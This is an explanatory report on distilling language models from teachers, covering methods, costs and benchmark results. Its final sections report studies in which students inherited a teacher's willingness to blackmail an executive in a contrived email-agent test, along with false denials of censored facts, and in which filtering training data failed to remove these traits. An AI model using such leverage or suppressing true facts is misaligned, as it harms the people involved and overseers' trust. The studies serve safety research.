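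Developers therefore tend to use imitation first, to bring the student near the teacher, and on-policy distillation afterwards. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes this order for the smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They first learned from answers written by the larger models, then wrote their own while training moved their logits closer to the teacher's. How close the two models are at the start also seems to matter when choosing a teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that on-policy distillation works only if the two models have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher has something new to offer. Successful training took place mostly on a small set of tokens that were already likely under both models and together held 97–99% of the probability.

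The alternative to this grading is ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives one reward for a whole answer. Lu gives the example of a question about how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan, which the student treats as plain arithmetic and gets wrong. With reinforcement learning, the student would learn only that its answer was wrong. The teacher's scores penalize most heavily the words that began the mistaken reasoning. They barely penalize the wrong final number, because it was entirely predictable from that reasoning. Lu describes this as a difference in how many bits the student learns from each answer: a fixed number with reinforcement learning, regardless of length, and a number that grows with the answer's length with distillation.

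On-policy distillation takes much less computation than reinforcement learning or imitating more text. Alibaba's engineers took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's text and continued its training on mathematics and code in two ways. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation took 1,800 and produced a higher score on a 2024 mathematics competition, 74.4% against 67.6%. Lu estimated that on-policy distillation reached a similar score to imitating more text with about a ninth of the computation if the text already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher still had to write it. These ratios are rough because Lu extrapolated the computation needed for the text-only run.

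Denser feedback explains only part of the advantage over reinforcement learning. Alibaba's 1,800 hours exclude the training of the teacher, which had already been through reinforcement learning. Lu tested a cleaner case by training a model with reinforcement learning and then distilling the result back into the model it had started from. The student caught up in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for the original training, and used roughly 50 to 100 times less computation. Lu interprets this to mean that most of the work in reinforcement learning is the search for a good strategy, which a student can copy without repeating the search. For a company with a strong internal model, this means that most of the computation behind a new ability goes into finding it the first time.

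The prompts don't need to contain much information. When Lu repeated the experiment with a single mathematics problem, which the student answered 5,120 times, the student roughly matched its teacher on the competition problems. The student learned from the teacher's scores, and the problem mostly served to produce answers for the teacher to score. A developer therefore can't assume that a short or narrow list of prompts will limit what a student learns.

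On-policy distillation can pass on a teacher's behaviour as well as its skills. LMSYS (2026) reports that a student learned to reason more briefly, as its teacher did, although it was rewarded only for agreeing with the teacher. In Lu's work, fine-tuning on company documents had reduced an assistant's score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. Distillation from an earlier version of the assistant raised the score to 83% without erasing what the assistant had learned about the company.

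Lu calls the score "unhackable" because a student can score well only by writing what the teacher would probably have written. This is an advantage over rewards that a model can earn by cheating. But if the teacher has a bad habit, the score also rewards the student every time it shows that habit.

### Several teachers, one student

With several specialists, the developer sends each prompt to the teacher for its field. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Xiaomi, gives the usual form of this, multi-teacher on-policy distillation. For a prompt x, each token of the student's answer gets

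score = ln p₍field of x₎(token) − ln q(token) + α · R

where p₍field of x₎ is the probability from the specialist in that field. R reflects an ordinary reward, such as whether the program worked, and α sets how much it counts. The teachers can thus pull the student one way while the results of its work pull it another.

DeepSeek-V4's training compares the student with its teachers across the whole vocabulary at every position, rather than only on the token the student chose. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the loss as a weighted sum of divergences, Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ). Scoring single tokens uses fewer resources, but DeepSeek's engineers found that the resulting estimates varied too much and often made training unstable.

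Extra teachers add little training time because they only read the student's answers, which is much faster than writing them. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that training steps took only 20% longer with three frozen models scoring each answer instead of one, since most of the time went on the student's writing. Memory is a tighter limit. The twelve teachers in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) have 250 billion parameters each and won't fit on the accelerators together, so the engineers keep copies in ordinary memory and swap each one in when its prompts come up. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a final stage with more than 40 teachers, which can differ in design from one another and from the student.

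Solar's twelve fields include human preference, safety and abstention as well as mathematics and coding, so its engineers too use teachers to shape conduct. Each prompt goes to exactly one teacher, so the safety teacher doesn't guide the student on coding tasks. If the coding teacher has learned to cut corners, the safety teacher will correct this in the student only as far as what the student learns from safety prompts carries over to code.

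When specialists and student share a design, a developer can also combine their parameters directly, for example by averaging them. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that merging recovers most of the gains from multi-teacher distillation, and that carefully tuned imitation of text matches it. Labs' gains may therefore depend less on the on-policy method than their reports suggest. *P²-MOPD* (2026) combines merging and distillation by treating a weighted mixture of the student and its frozen specialists as one model, and training the mixture weights along with the student. Merging weakens containment most directly, because the released model then includes some of the unreleased teacher's own parameters, blended with others, as well as an imitation of its behaviour.

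### Filtering, judging and setting tasks

A teacher can shape a student without producing text that the student imitates. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba's engineers used an older released model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to filter the questions for Qwen3's first round of reasoning training. They removed questions whose answers it classified as hard to verify, and questions it could answer without step-by-step reasoning, so its abilities determined which questions counted as too easy. In a later stage, the same model scored Qwen3's answers to some questions against a reference answer.

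Judges like this are common where no program can check the result. To judge MiMo's helpfulness and safety, Xiaomi's engineers had what they call an advanced language model compare its answers with detailed written criteria. DeepSeek-V4 acts as its own judge, so that arrangement has no separate teacher that could be withheld, and training improves its judging and answering together.

A pass or fail judgement conveys at most one bit of information, and picking the best of eight answers conveys at most three, although each answer may be thousands of tokens long. The judge only assesses what the student has already written, so it can't supply a fact or technique that is missing from all the student's answers. But it can change how often the student does something, and the effect adds up over many thousands of judgements. Judgements seem to pass on preferences much more easily than skills. For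 example, a judge that slightly prefers flattering answers would produce a more flattering student, even if the judge never flattered anyone itself.

Setting tasks also affects the student, by determining what it practises. Of the 320,000 tasks that *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* lists for training agents, 230,000 have synthetic prompts. The system that builds the web-search tasks starts from one topic and adds linked facts until the answer takes many steps to find. Where a model writes such tasks, its influence is hard to trace in the student. It may leave gaps in the student's skills more than it passes on habits, because the student gets no practice at anything the tasks leave out.

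### What each stage can pass on

What a student inherits depends on the teacher's stage of training as well as the method. A base model has no settled character as an assistant, and can imitate a rude forum post, a legal contract or a polite chatbot, depending on the text so far. A student that learns from a base model's probabilities can pick up its knowledge, the patterns it has learned in text, and its mistakes, but not a particular assistant's way of refusing requests or admitting errors, because the teacher doesn't have one yet.

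Maverick was probably in this position, since it was codistilled during pretraining. However, Meta does not say which version of Behemoth it used, and could have run the extra forward passes on a later one.

An assistant's answers reflect how it behaves as well as what it knows, so a student fine-tuned on them can learn both. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that R1 went through reinforcement learning with a dedicated safety reward, based on 106,000 prompts that people or software had labelled safe or unsafe. R1's students had no reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek documents no separate safety training for them. If the 8-billion-parameter Llama student declines a dangerous request, it must have learned to do so from R1's answers or from Llama's pretraining. The 70-billion-parameter student's refusals are harder to trace, because DeepSeek started it from a version of Llama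 that had already been trained as an assistant.

Qwen3-8B also skipped reinforcement learning and was trained on both the text and the token probabilities of a finished assistant, so it could easily have taken on that teacher's character. Gemma 3 could have too, since it also learned from an instruction-tuned teacher.

Later training can change any behaviour a student has copied from its teacher. After learning from Behemoth, Maverick went through its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which probably produced much of its behaviour with users. When a student learns from specialist models in its last stage of training, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash does, no later training weakens what it copied.

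## How much of the teacher's ability the student gains

### Behemoth and Maverick compared

When Meta previewed Behemoth in April 2025, it published scores on several tests for which Maverick also has scores. Besides MMLU Pro, these include GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and MMMU (college-level questions about images). Maverick's scores come from Meta's model card. Behemoth's scores come from VentureBeat for MMLU Pro and GPQA Diamond, and from Meta's launch chart for LiveCodeBench and MMMU.

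| Test | Behemoth (288 billion active parameters) | Maverick (17 billion) | Maverick's score as a share of Behemoth's |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 82.2% | 80.5% | 98% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.7% | 69.8% | 95% |
| LiveCodeBench | 49.4% | 43.4% | 88% |
| MMMU | 76.1% | 73.4% | 96% |

Maverick uses a seventeenth as many parameters per token as Behemoth, yet it scored within four points of Behemoth on every test except programming, where it trailed by six. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the gap there is about eight questions.

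The two models may differ more on unfamiliar tasks. Vals AI (2025), a company that tests models, ranked Maverick fifth of 27 on both MMLU Pro and GPQA Diamond, but 28th of 34 on TaxEval, one of its private tests. Developers can't train on private questions, even by accident, so Maverick's scores on public tests probably overstate its general ability. Behemoth's scores may also overstate its ability, but nobody outside Meta could run the model to check.

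Even with perfectly reliable scores, we couldn't determine how much of Maverick's ability came from Behemoth, because Maverick would have learned a great deal without a teacher. Meta reported "substantial quality improvements" from codistillation, which suggests that its engineers compared versions with and without it. But the announcement gives no scores for a Maverick trained without Behemoth, and *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a news report on the launch, lists the distillation details as undisclosed.

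Other Llama models make poor substitutes for that missing comparison. Scout has the same number of active parameters as Maverick and scored 12.6 points lower on GPQA Diamond, but it has far fewer parameters in total and may have learned from Behemoth too. Maverick's base model scored 62.9% on MMLU Pro, compared with 61.6% for Llama 3.1 405B, even though Maverick uses only 17 billion parameters per token and the older model uses all 405 billion. But Meta had also changed the design and the training data since releasing Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

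### Training with and without a teacher

To measure a teacher's contribution, a developer has to train the same student with and without the teacher. Google did this for Gemma 2. According to its 2024 technical report, a model with 2 billion parameters averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks after training on 500 billion tokens of text without a teacher, and 67.7 when a teacher with 7 billion parameters supplied soft targets. So a teacher can clearly help, at least when both students train on the same amount of text. But the run with the teacher took more compute, since Google also had to train the teacher and run it over the text.

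Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, took those costs into account. The researchers, at Apple and Oxford, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, at a temperature of 1. The researchers then measured each student's cross-entropy loss on real text. A loss of 2.3, for example, means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 10%. They found that this formula predicts the student's loss:

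Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−c₀) · (1 + (Lₜ / (d₁ · L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁·f₁) · (A / Nₛ^α + B / Dₛ^β)^γ

Lₛ is the student's loss and Lₜ the teacher's. L₀ is the loss the student would have reached by learning from the same amount of text without a teacher. Nₛ is the student's number of parameters and Dₛ the number of tokens it learns from. The other letters are constants the researchers fitted to their experiments.

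Everything after the first Lₜ measures how far the student falls short of its teacher. This shortfall shrinks as the student gets larger or reads more text, and with unlimited size and text, the student's loss would fall to the teacher's. The formula matched the experiments to within about 1%, including for stronger models than those the researchers had fitted it to. The teacher's size doesn't appear in the formula, so a large teacher and a small one with the same loss would produce equally good students.

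If the computation needed for the teacher is ignored and text is limited, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training. Ordinary training always catches up with enough text or computation, but takes longer for larger students. A student trained on real text can eventually reach the lowest loss its size allows. Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's imperfect predictions, so the student reaches that loss only if the teacher suits it ideally.

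The full cost of distillation has three parts:

computation = 3·F(student)·Dₛ + F(teacher)·Dₛ + 3·F(teacher)·Dₜ

F is the compute needed per token for one forward pass, and Dₜ is the number of tokens used to train the teacher. The three terms cover training the student, running the teacher over the student's text, and training the teacher. When Busbridge and colleagues counted all three, a developer who wanted only one student always did better to skip the teacher and use all the compute for ordinary training. Distillation can be the better choice if the teacher already exists, will teach several students, or has some other use. Meta, for example, also planned to release its teacher, Behemoth, as a product.

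If Llama 4 Behemoth trained on 30 trillion tokens, its pretraining took roughly 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, more than twenty times as many as Llama 4 Maverick's. To use that much computation to train Maverick instead, Meta would have needed about 500 trillion more tokens, far more than it had assembled. For a developer with plenty of computation but too little good text, a teacher may keep its advantage much longer than the equal-compute comparison suggests. This is a guess, because Llama 4 is far larger than anything in the experiments and has a different design.

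The study covers only pretraining on English web text. There, its results suggest that a teacher mostly helps a student reach a given level sooner, without raising the highest level the student could reach. A company that withholds the teacher but releases its student may thus be giving the public earlier access to an ability that the student could have gained from more text.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

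Improving the teacher helps the student up to a point, after which further improvement makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. In the formula, a better teacher has a lower Lₜ, which lowers the student's loss but also increases the shortfall. Suppose a teacher has a loss of 2.20 and its student falls 0.20 short, ending at 2.40. A teacher with a loss of 2.10 may be so much harder to imitate that the student falls 0.35 short and ends at 2.45.

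Busbridge and colleagues found that the student's predictions moved further from the teacher's as the teacher improved, in every case they tested. They attribute this to a difference in learning capacity, which depends on more than size because it includes how well training can find a good solution as well as how much the model can represent. The best teacher therefore depends on the student, and a larger student can make use of a stronger teacher. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had already proposed that a developer could predict the ideal teacher's size from the student's, based on small experiments in which the researchers made each student by cutting down its teacher.

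A company's most powerful internal model may be a poor teacher for a model small enough to run on a phone. If this effect were dependable, much of the internal model's ability would stay inside the company. But developers can get around it by distilling the teacher into a medium-sized model first and using that to teach the small one, or by leaving out examples that are too hard for the student.

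*TeacherGRPO* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead adapted the teacher to the student before distillation. Using ordinary distillation for this step made the teacher's reasoning collapse. The paper's method avoided this, and its students did significantly better than those from other approaches on a range of reasoning tests. Codistillation might help in a similar way if Behemoth's early predictions were easier for Maverick to follow.

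The capacity gap may also matter less when the student learns from written reasoning. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) accepts that other researchers have found the effect in this setting, but argues that explanations developed for soft targets don't automatically apply to text. It also questions whether the usual tests reflect how developers would use the students. Teacher and student can be mismatched in style as well as strength, for example when the teacher's reasoning is much longer than the student's usually is.

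### DeepSeek-R1 and its six students

The best-known results for student models trained on a teacher's text come from DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1, which gives scores for the teacher and all six students. The benchmarks include AIME 2024, a difficult high school mathematics competition, and MATH-500, a set of mostly easier problems.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
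|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

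The 14-billion-parameter student reached 87% of R1's score on the competition, although R1 has 671 billion parameters. How much a student seems to have learned depends heavily on the test. The smallest student reached 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 26% of R1's score on LiveCodeBench.

A student's earlier training matters too. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student beat the slightly larger Llama student on both mathematics tests, probably because DeepSeek started it from a version of Qwen already specialised in mathematics. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student does nearly twice as much arithmetic per token as R1 but scores lower than R1 on all four tests. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve the students further.

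### Full reasoning against summaries

A student model can learn poorly from a strong teacher if it sees only part of the teacher's work. Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI shows users only a summary of this text, partly to stop competitors from training on the original. In November 2026, OpenAI published an experiment on how much difference this makes. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a report from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the scores.

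OpenAI's engineers had a teacher of about the same class as GPT-6 Astra do programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. They trained one copy of a student model on the teacher's full reasoning and another copy on summaries of that reasoning. They then gave both students a small amount of reinforcement learning and tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known software flaws, and on another security test, SEC-bench Pro.

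| Test | Stage | Student taught with summaries | Student taught with full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

These scores are for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count. With about 16,000 tokens, the student taught with summaries scored higher on ExploitBench instead, by 18.0% to 13.6%. The student taught with full reasoning had probably learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. Teaching with full reasoning therefore seems to help most with problems that need a lot of thought.

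*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that training a student on the teacher's full reasoning from coding and defensive work made the student better at exploiting flaws. OpenAI concluded that full reasoning from permitted tasks can teach skills that apply well beyond them. If so, a developer can't keep an offensive ability out of a student just by giving the teacher harmless tasks.

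OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its hidden reasoning is worth protecting, though it also published the result that went against that interest. Full reasoning is also longer than a summary, so the student that received it may have benefited partly from training on more text. Even so, the experiment is a reasonable guide to what a company's own student can gain, because the company can train it on all of the teacher's reasoning.

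Reinforcement learning contributed more to the final scores on SEC-bench Pro than the choice of teaching material. It raised the score of the student taught with summaries by 29 points, from almost zero, while the students' final scores differed by only 8 points. But on ExploitBench the gap between the students grew from 6 points to 10, so further training does not always make up for poorer teaching.

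### Would the student have learned it anyway?

To estimate how much a student gains from R1, DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model without R1's answers, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, while a student of the same size trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% and 57.2%. This suggests that the student gained abilities from R1 that reinforcement learning alone would not have produced with a reasonable amount of compute.

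Less than two months later, a result from Alibaba cast doubt on that conclusion. In March 2025 the company released QwQ-32B, a model of the same size, and reported that it scored 79.5% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, nearly matching R1. Alibaba did not describe the data used to train the starting checkpoint, so another teacher model may have contributed. Still, DeepSeek's result may have reflected its particular training run more than any limit on what a 32-billion-parameter model can learn without a teacher.

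*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* points out that studies disagree about whether distillation or reinforcement learning improves reasoning more. The question is hard to settle partly because a model with a higher score may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or may just be more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

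Giving a model many attempts at each problem helps show whether distillation taught it new abilities or made it more reliable at what it could already do. Alibaba did this with its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, whose AIME 2024 score rose more with on-policy distillation than with reinforcement learning. According to the Qwen3 technical report, the student could solve 90.0% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts before either kind of training. Reinforcement learning left that figure unchanged, while distillation raised it to 93.3%, a gain of one problem out of 30. Distillation mostly made the student more reliable, and there is only weak evidence that it taught the student to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

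A student that already has an ability in some form may not need a stronger teacher. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning in two ways. The first version learned from text written by DeepSeek V4 Flash. The second got hints about its own mistakes, wrote corrected continuations, and learned from those. The second version matched the first each time they repeated the training from a different random starting point. With answers limited to 8,000 tokens, the second version scored 83.61% on the FinanceReasoning test, slightly above the 81.93% scored by Kimi K3, a much more expensive model.

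The study comes from CTGT, which markets its models to the finance industry, and the token limit may have hurt models that reason at greater length. The hints also gave the student some outside help. But financial reasoning is a skill that a capable general model largely has already, so the result is plausible. When the student almost never succeeds, self-distillation gives it hardly any good answers to learn from.

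Some students outperform their teachers. Busbridge and colleagues saw this in several pretraining runs, although in their formula the student always falls a little short. In a 2023 OpenAI study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model of about GPT-2's ability. With some changes to the training method, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far above its teacher. It can't have learned that ability from GPT-2-level answers, so the training must have drawn on what GPT-4 already knew.

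For the public, it also matters whether an ability is already available elsewhere. When Meta released Maverick, anyone had been able to download R1 for more than two months. In VentureBeat's comparison, Behemoth scored slightly higher than R1 on GPQA Diamond (73.7% against 71.5%) and slightly lower on MATH-500 (95.0% against 97.3%). So whatever Maverick learned from Behemoth probably gave the public few abilities they couldn't already get from R1. The same would not be true of a student taught by a model far ahead of anything public, as Anthropic considered Mythos Preview to be at hacking.

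### What small students seem to lose

The R1 students appear to keep less of their teacher's scientific knowledge than of its mathematical skill. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%, the 7-billion-parameter student kept about half of R1's points above that level. It kept 70% of R1's score on AIME 2024 and 95% on MATH-500. The student's earlier specialisation in mathematics explains some of this difference. But DeepSeek got a similar pattern in May 2025, when it used an updated R1 to teach an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without that specialisation. That student scored 86.0% on AIME 2024 against its teacher's 91.4%, but only 61.1% on GPQA Diamond against 81.0%.

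A plausible reason for the difference is that a model can solve many competition problems by combining a modest number of techniques, but it has to store each obscure fact in its parameters. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models on invented biographies and found that they could store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters has room for about 2 gigabytes of facts, and one with R1's 671 billion has room for more than 80 times as much. If this holds for larger models, no method of distillation could fit all of R1's knowledge into the 8-billion-parameter student. Maverick would lose less of Behemoth's knowledge than its 17 billion active parameters suggest, because it has 400 billion parameters in all, a fifth of Behemoth's total.

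GPQA Diamond is an imperfect test of whether small students lose rare knowledge, because its questions also require reasoning. DeepSeek tested R1 on SimpleQA, which tests recall of short and often obscure facts, but published no SimpleQA scores for the students. It also tested only the teacher on SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real bugs in large programs. The evidence that small students lose rare knowledge is therefore fairly good but indirect, and the evidence that they struggle with long tasks is weaker.

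Two models that perform similarly on short tasks could still differ greatly on long ones. Suppose a teacher gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its student 99.7%. On a task of 10 steps, they would succeed 99% and 97% of the time, a gap that many benchmarks would barely detect. On a task of 500 steps with no chance to correct mistakes, the teacher would succeed about 61% of the time and the student only 22%. Real agents can often notice and correct errors, which would narrow the gap if the student had also learned to do that.

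## Which of the teacher's habits and values the student inherits

Students often pick up some of their teachers' dispositions as well as their skills, but researchers can't yet predict which dispositions will pass on. The most detailed evidence comes from two studies of Gemini that Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in June 2026.

### How much of Gemini's conduct comes from SFT

The team began with pretrained-only copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It gave them Gemini's normal SFT, skipped reinforcement learning and all other training, and compared them with the production models. Some tests posed ethical dilemmas or measured how often the models refused harmful and harmless requests. In another, the models had to make a program run faster and could cheat instead. The team also gave the models 50,000 anonymised prompts from Google AI Studio users and had another model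 check the responses for bad behaviour. On all of these tests, the SFT-only models scored very close to the production models.

The team had not expected this result. A student most often imitates another model's text during SFT, so if SFT also settles most of a model's conduct, the choice of teacher matters a great deal. But the result covers pretraining and SFT together and doesn't show how much each contributes. The team also warns that it may not hold for other developers' models or future versions of Gemini. It may well hold less for a model like DeepSeek-V4, which learns from its specialist teachers after SFT.

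### Same prompts, different teachers

To find out what the teacher contributes, the team studied three traits that distinguish SFT-only Gemini from other models. The first is negative emotion, such as despair or self-reproach when a user keeps telling the model it is wrong. The second is date confusion, where the model doubts that it is really 2026 when asked to summarise documents from that year. The third is blackmail, in a highly contrived test where a model working as a company's email agent discovers an executive's affair and can use it as leverage.

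Google DeepMind fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts, picked at random from the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Only the answers differed between runs. One set was the original answers in Olmo's data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote another, and two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, wrote one each.

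The student resorted to blackmail and showed confusion about the date after learning from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not after learning from Olmo's data. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the student's scores on both traits also broadly rose and fell with the teacher's, though the match was far from exact. Students doubted the date less often than their teachers did but blackmailed more often, so a developer who tested only the teacher would have underestimated how often the student would blackmail.

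The Gemini student trained on Olmo's data noticed the opportunity for blackmail only slightly less often than the other Gemini students, but when it did notice, it was the least likely to use it. Failure to notice therefore doesn't explain the students' results, though it is probably why Olmo itself, a weaker model, almost never blackmails.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's own SFT prompts to Olmo's, and then stayed about the same whichever model wrote the answers. Pretraining also seems to contribute, because Olmo's base model showed much less negative emotion than Gemini's after training on the same data.

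Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), who introduced the test in *Gemma Needs Help*, found that post-training played a larger role in Gemma. They had base and finished models continue the same partly written answers. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and Olmo expressed similar amounts of distress. Post-training then reduced it in Qwen and Olmo but increased it in Gemma. When the opening was neutral, the finished Gemma model expressed high distress in 6% of its continuations, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the finished Qwen and Olmo.

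### Deleting answers and replacing them

An obvious way to keep a student from inheriting a teacher's bad habit is to delete the examples that show it. The DeepMind team tested this by combining answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Olmo in different ways. When the team mixed them at random, date confusion rose steadily with Gemini's share of the answers. Blackmail emerged at a smaller Gemini share, though those results were noisier.

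The team then looked for the examples responsible. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer from Gemini or Olmo that mentioned a date, and 540 had one that involved role-play. The student still became confused about dates when it was trained on Gemini's answers to the date prompts and Olmo's answers to the rest, but not when the sources were swapped. The same pattern held for role-play prompts and blackmail.

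Deleting the prompts that seemed to cause the trait changed almost nothing, because the student still learned it from Gemini's other answers.

One explanation is that deletion leaves the student with no examples of how to handle a date or a role-play, so it has to generalize from everything else the teacher wrote. A replacement answer gives it an example of different behavior. Gemini's answers to the date prompts are therefore enough to cause date confusion but not necessary for it, because the trait survives without them as long as nothing in the training data contradicts it.

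The team thinks Gemini blackmails largely because it tends to play along with fictional scenarios. If so, the student inherits that tendency, and its blackmail rate may overstate the danger to real people. This is only mildly reassuring for a model that works as an agent, since it has to recognise when a situation is real.

Almost every set of Gemini answers that the team added to Olmo's data also increased blackmail. One of the sets that did so covered 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, chosen because at least one of the two models had refused to answer them. These examples made up less than 1% of the training data, and few developers would think to look for the source of blackmail among refusals.

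### A replication with open models

Arthur Conmy, who works on post-training at Google DeepMind, repeated the work with models that anyone can download. Conmy ran the experiments while independent of any employer, although members of the original team gave feedback. Each experiment used 20,000 prompts from Olmo's data and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole student. For negative emotion, generating the answers and training one student cost about $33, excluding filtering.

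In the blackmail experiment, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run when its assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans. The student, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, blackmailed in about 5% of runs before distillation and 26% afterwards. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26%. Replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with a small Qwen model's answers cut the rate to 8.7%. The Qwen model itself blackmailed in only 2% of runs, so some of Gemma's influence probably remained.

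The same teacher didn't pass on blackmail to another student, the base model of Qwen3.5-9B, whose rate stayed at 0–1%. Both students used tools unreliably and engaged with the scenario, so the explanation Conmy considered, that the Qwen student was worse at both, seems unlikely. In one run, the Qwen student read the emails about the affair, dismissed them as personal and sent a warning about business strategy instead. It is unclear why this student didn't learn to blackmail. A third student, Llama 3.2 3B, also showed almost no blackmail, but its result means little because it was too small to follow the scenario coherently.

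Conmy also tested political censorship, using questions from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026). For that paper, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues wrote 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, and compiled more than 1,500 facts to check the answers against. Chinese models often deny these facts but sometimes state them correctly, which suggests that the models contain the knowledge but have learned to suppress it.

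The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the facts. Its student, the base model of Llama 3.2 3B, denied about 1% before training. Conmy used a classifier to remove every example it found that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects, which was only four in 20,000. After training on the rest, the student denied about 35%. The 1% figure may exaggerate the change, because a base model often rambles instead of answering and so denies very little. But getting better at answering questions would not by itself explain why the student denied true facts about Tiananmen.

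Adding good answers again worked where deletion had failed. When Conmy added 660 questions about China with honest answers from Gemma, the student's rate of false denials fell to about 5%. When Qwen answered the same questions instead, the rate rose to 48%.

Negative emotion also passed from teacher to student, unlike in DeepMind's study, when the Qwen3.5-9B base model was trained on answers from Gemma 3 27B, one of the most easily distressed models in Soligo and colleagues' tests. Even after Conmy removed every answer with a trace of negative emotion, the student averaged 0.68 for negative emotion on a scale from 0 to 10. It scored much lower than its teacher but higher than a student of Llama 3.1 70B. A teacher's effect may have been hard to see in DeepMind's study because the student started from a Gemini base model that was prone to negative emotion even when trained on Olmo's data.

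### Competing explanations

The DeepMind team listed seven possible reasons why deleting examples fails. Its results are evidence against most of them, at least for blackmail and date confusion.

The two traits appeared or disappeared depending on the answers, even though the prompts were identical in every run, so neither pretraining nor the prompts alone can explain them. Both explanations remain plausible for negative emotion. Pretraining could have fixed it so firmly that no SFT would remove it, or the prompts could cause it by skewing the student or by leaving its behaviour in some situations undecided.

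Subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data unrelated to it, could also defeat a filter. Anthropic reported that this happens only when teacher and student share a base model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash do not share one, and neither do the models in Conmy's experiments.

The student may also learn from the answers that it is Gemini, and then behave as its pretraining text describes Gemini behaving. Students can misidentify themselves. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes a base model that called itself Claude in 2.8% of samples after training on answers written by people, and in 52.8% after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little such effect.

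Identity doesn't seem to explain the inherited traits. If the student took on everything it associated with Gemini, the three traits should have appeared and disappeared together. Conmy tested the idea more directly by removing every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but was just as negative as before.

Two serious explanations remain. The answers that pass the filter may contain mild versions of the trait, which the student then learns to exaggerate. Or the student may infer a whole character from thousands of small clues and adopt traits that usually go with it. Date confusion increased steadily as the team added Gemini's answers, which is modest evidence for the second explanation, but mild examples scattered through the data could produce the same pattern.

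Conmy's stricter filter removed every answer that any of several checks had flagged for negative emotion. This doubled the number removed to almost 2,000, but the student's average fell only from 0.68 to 0.63. If missed examples are responsible, the negative emotion in them is too faint for repeated checks to detect.

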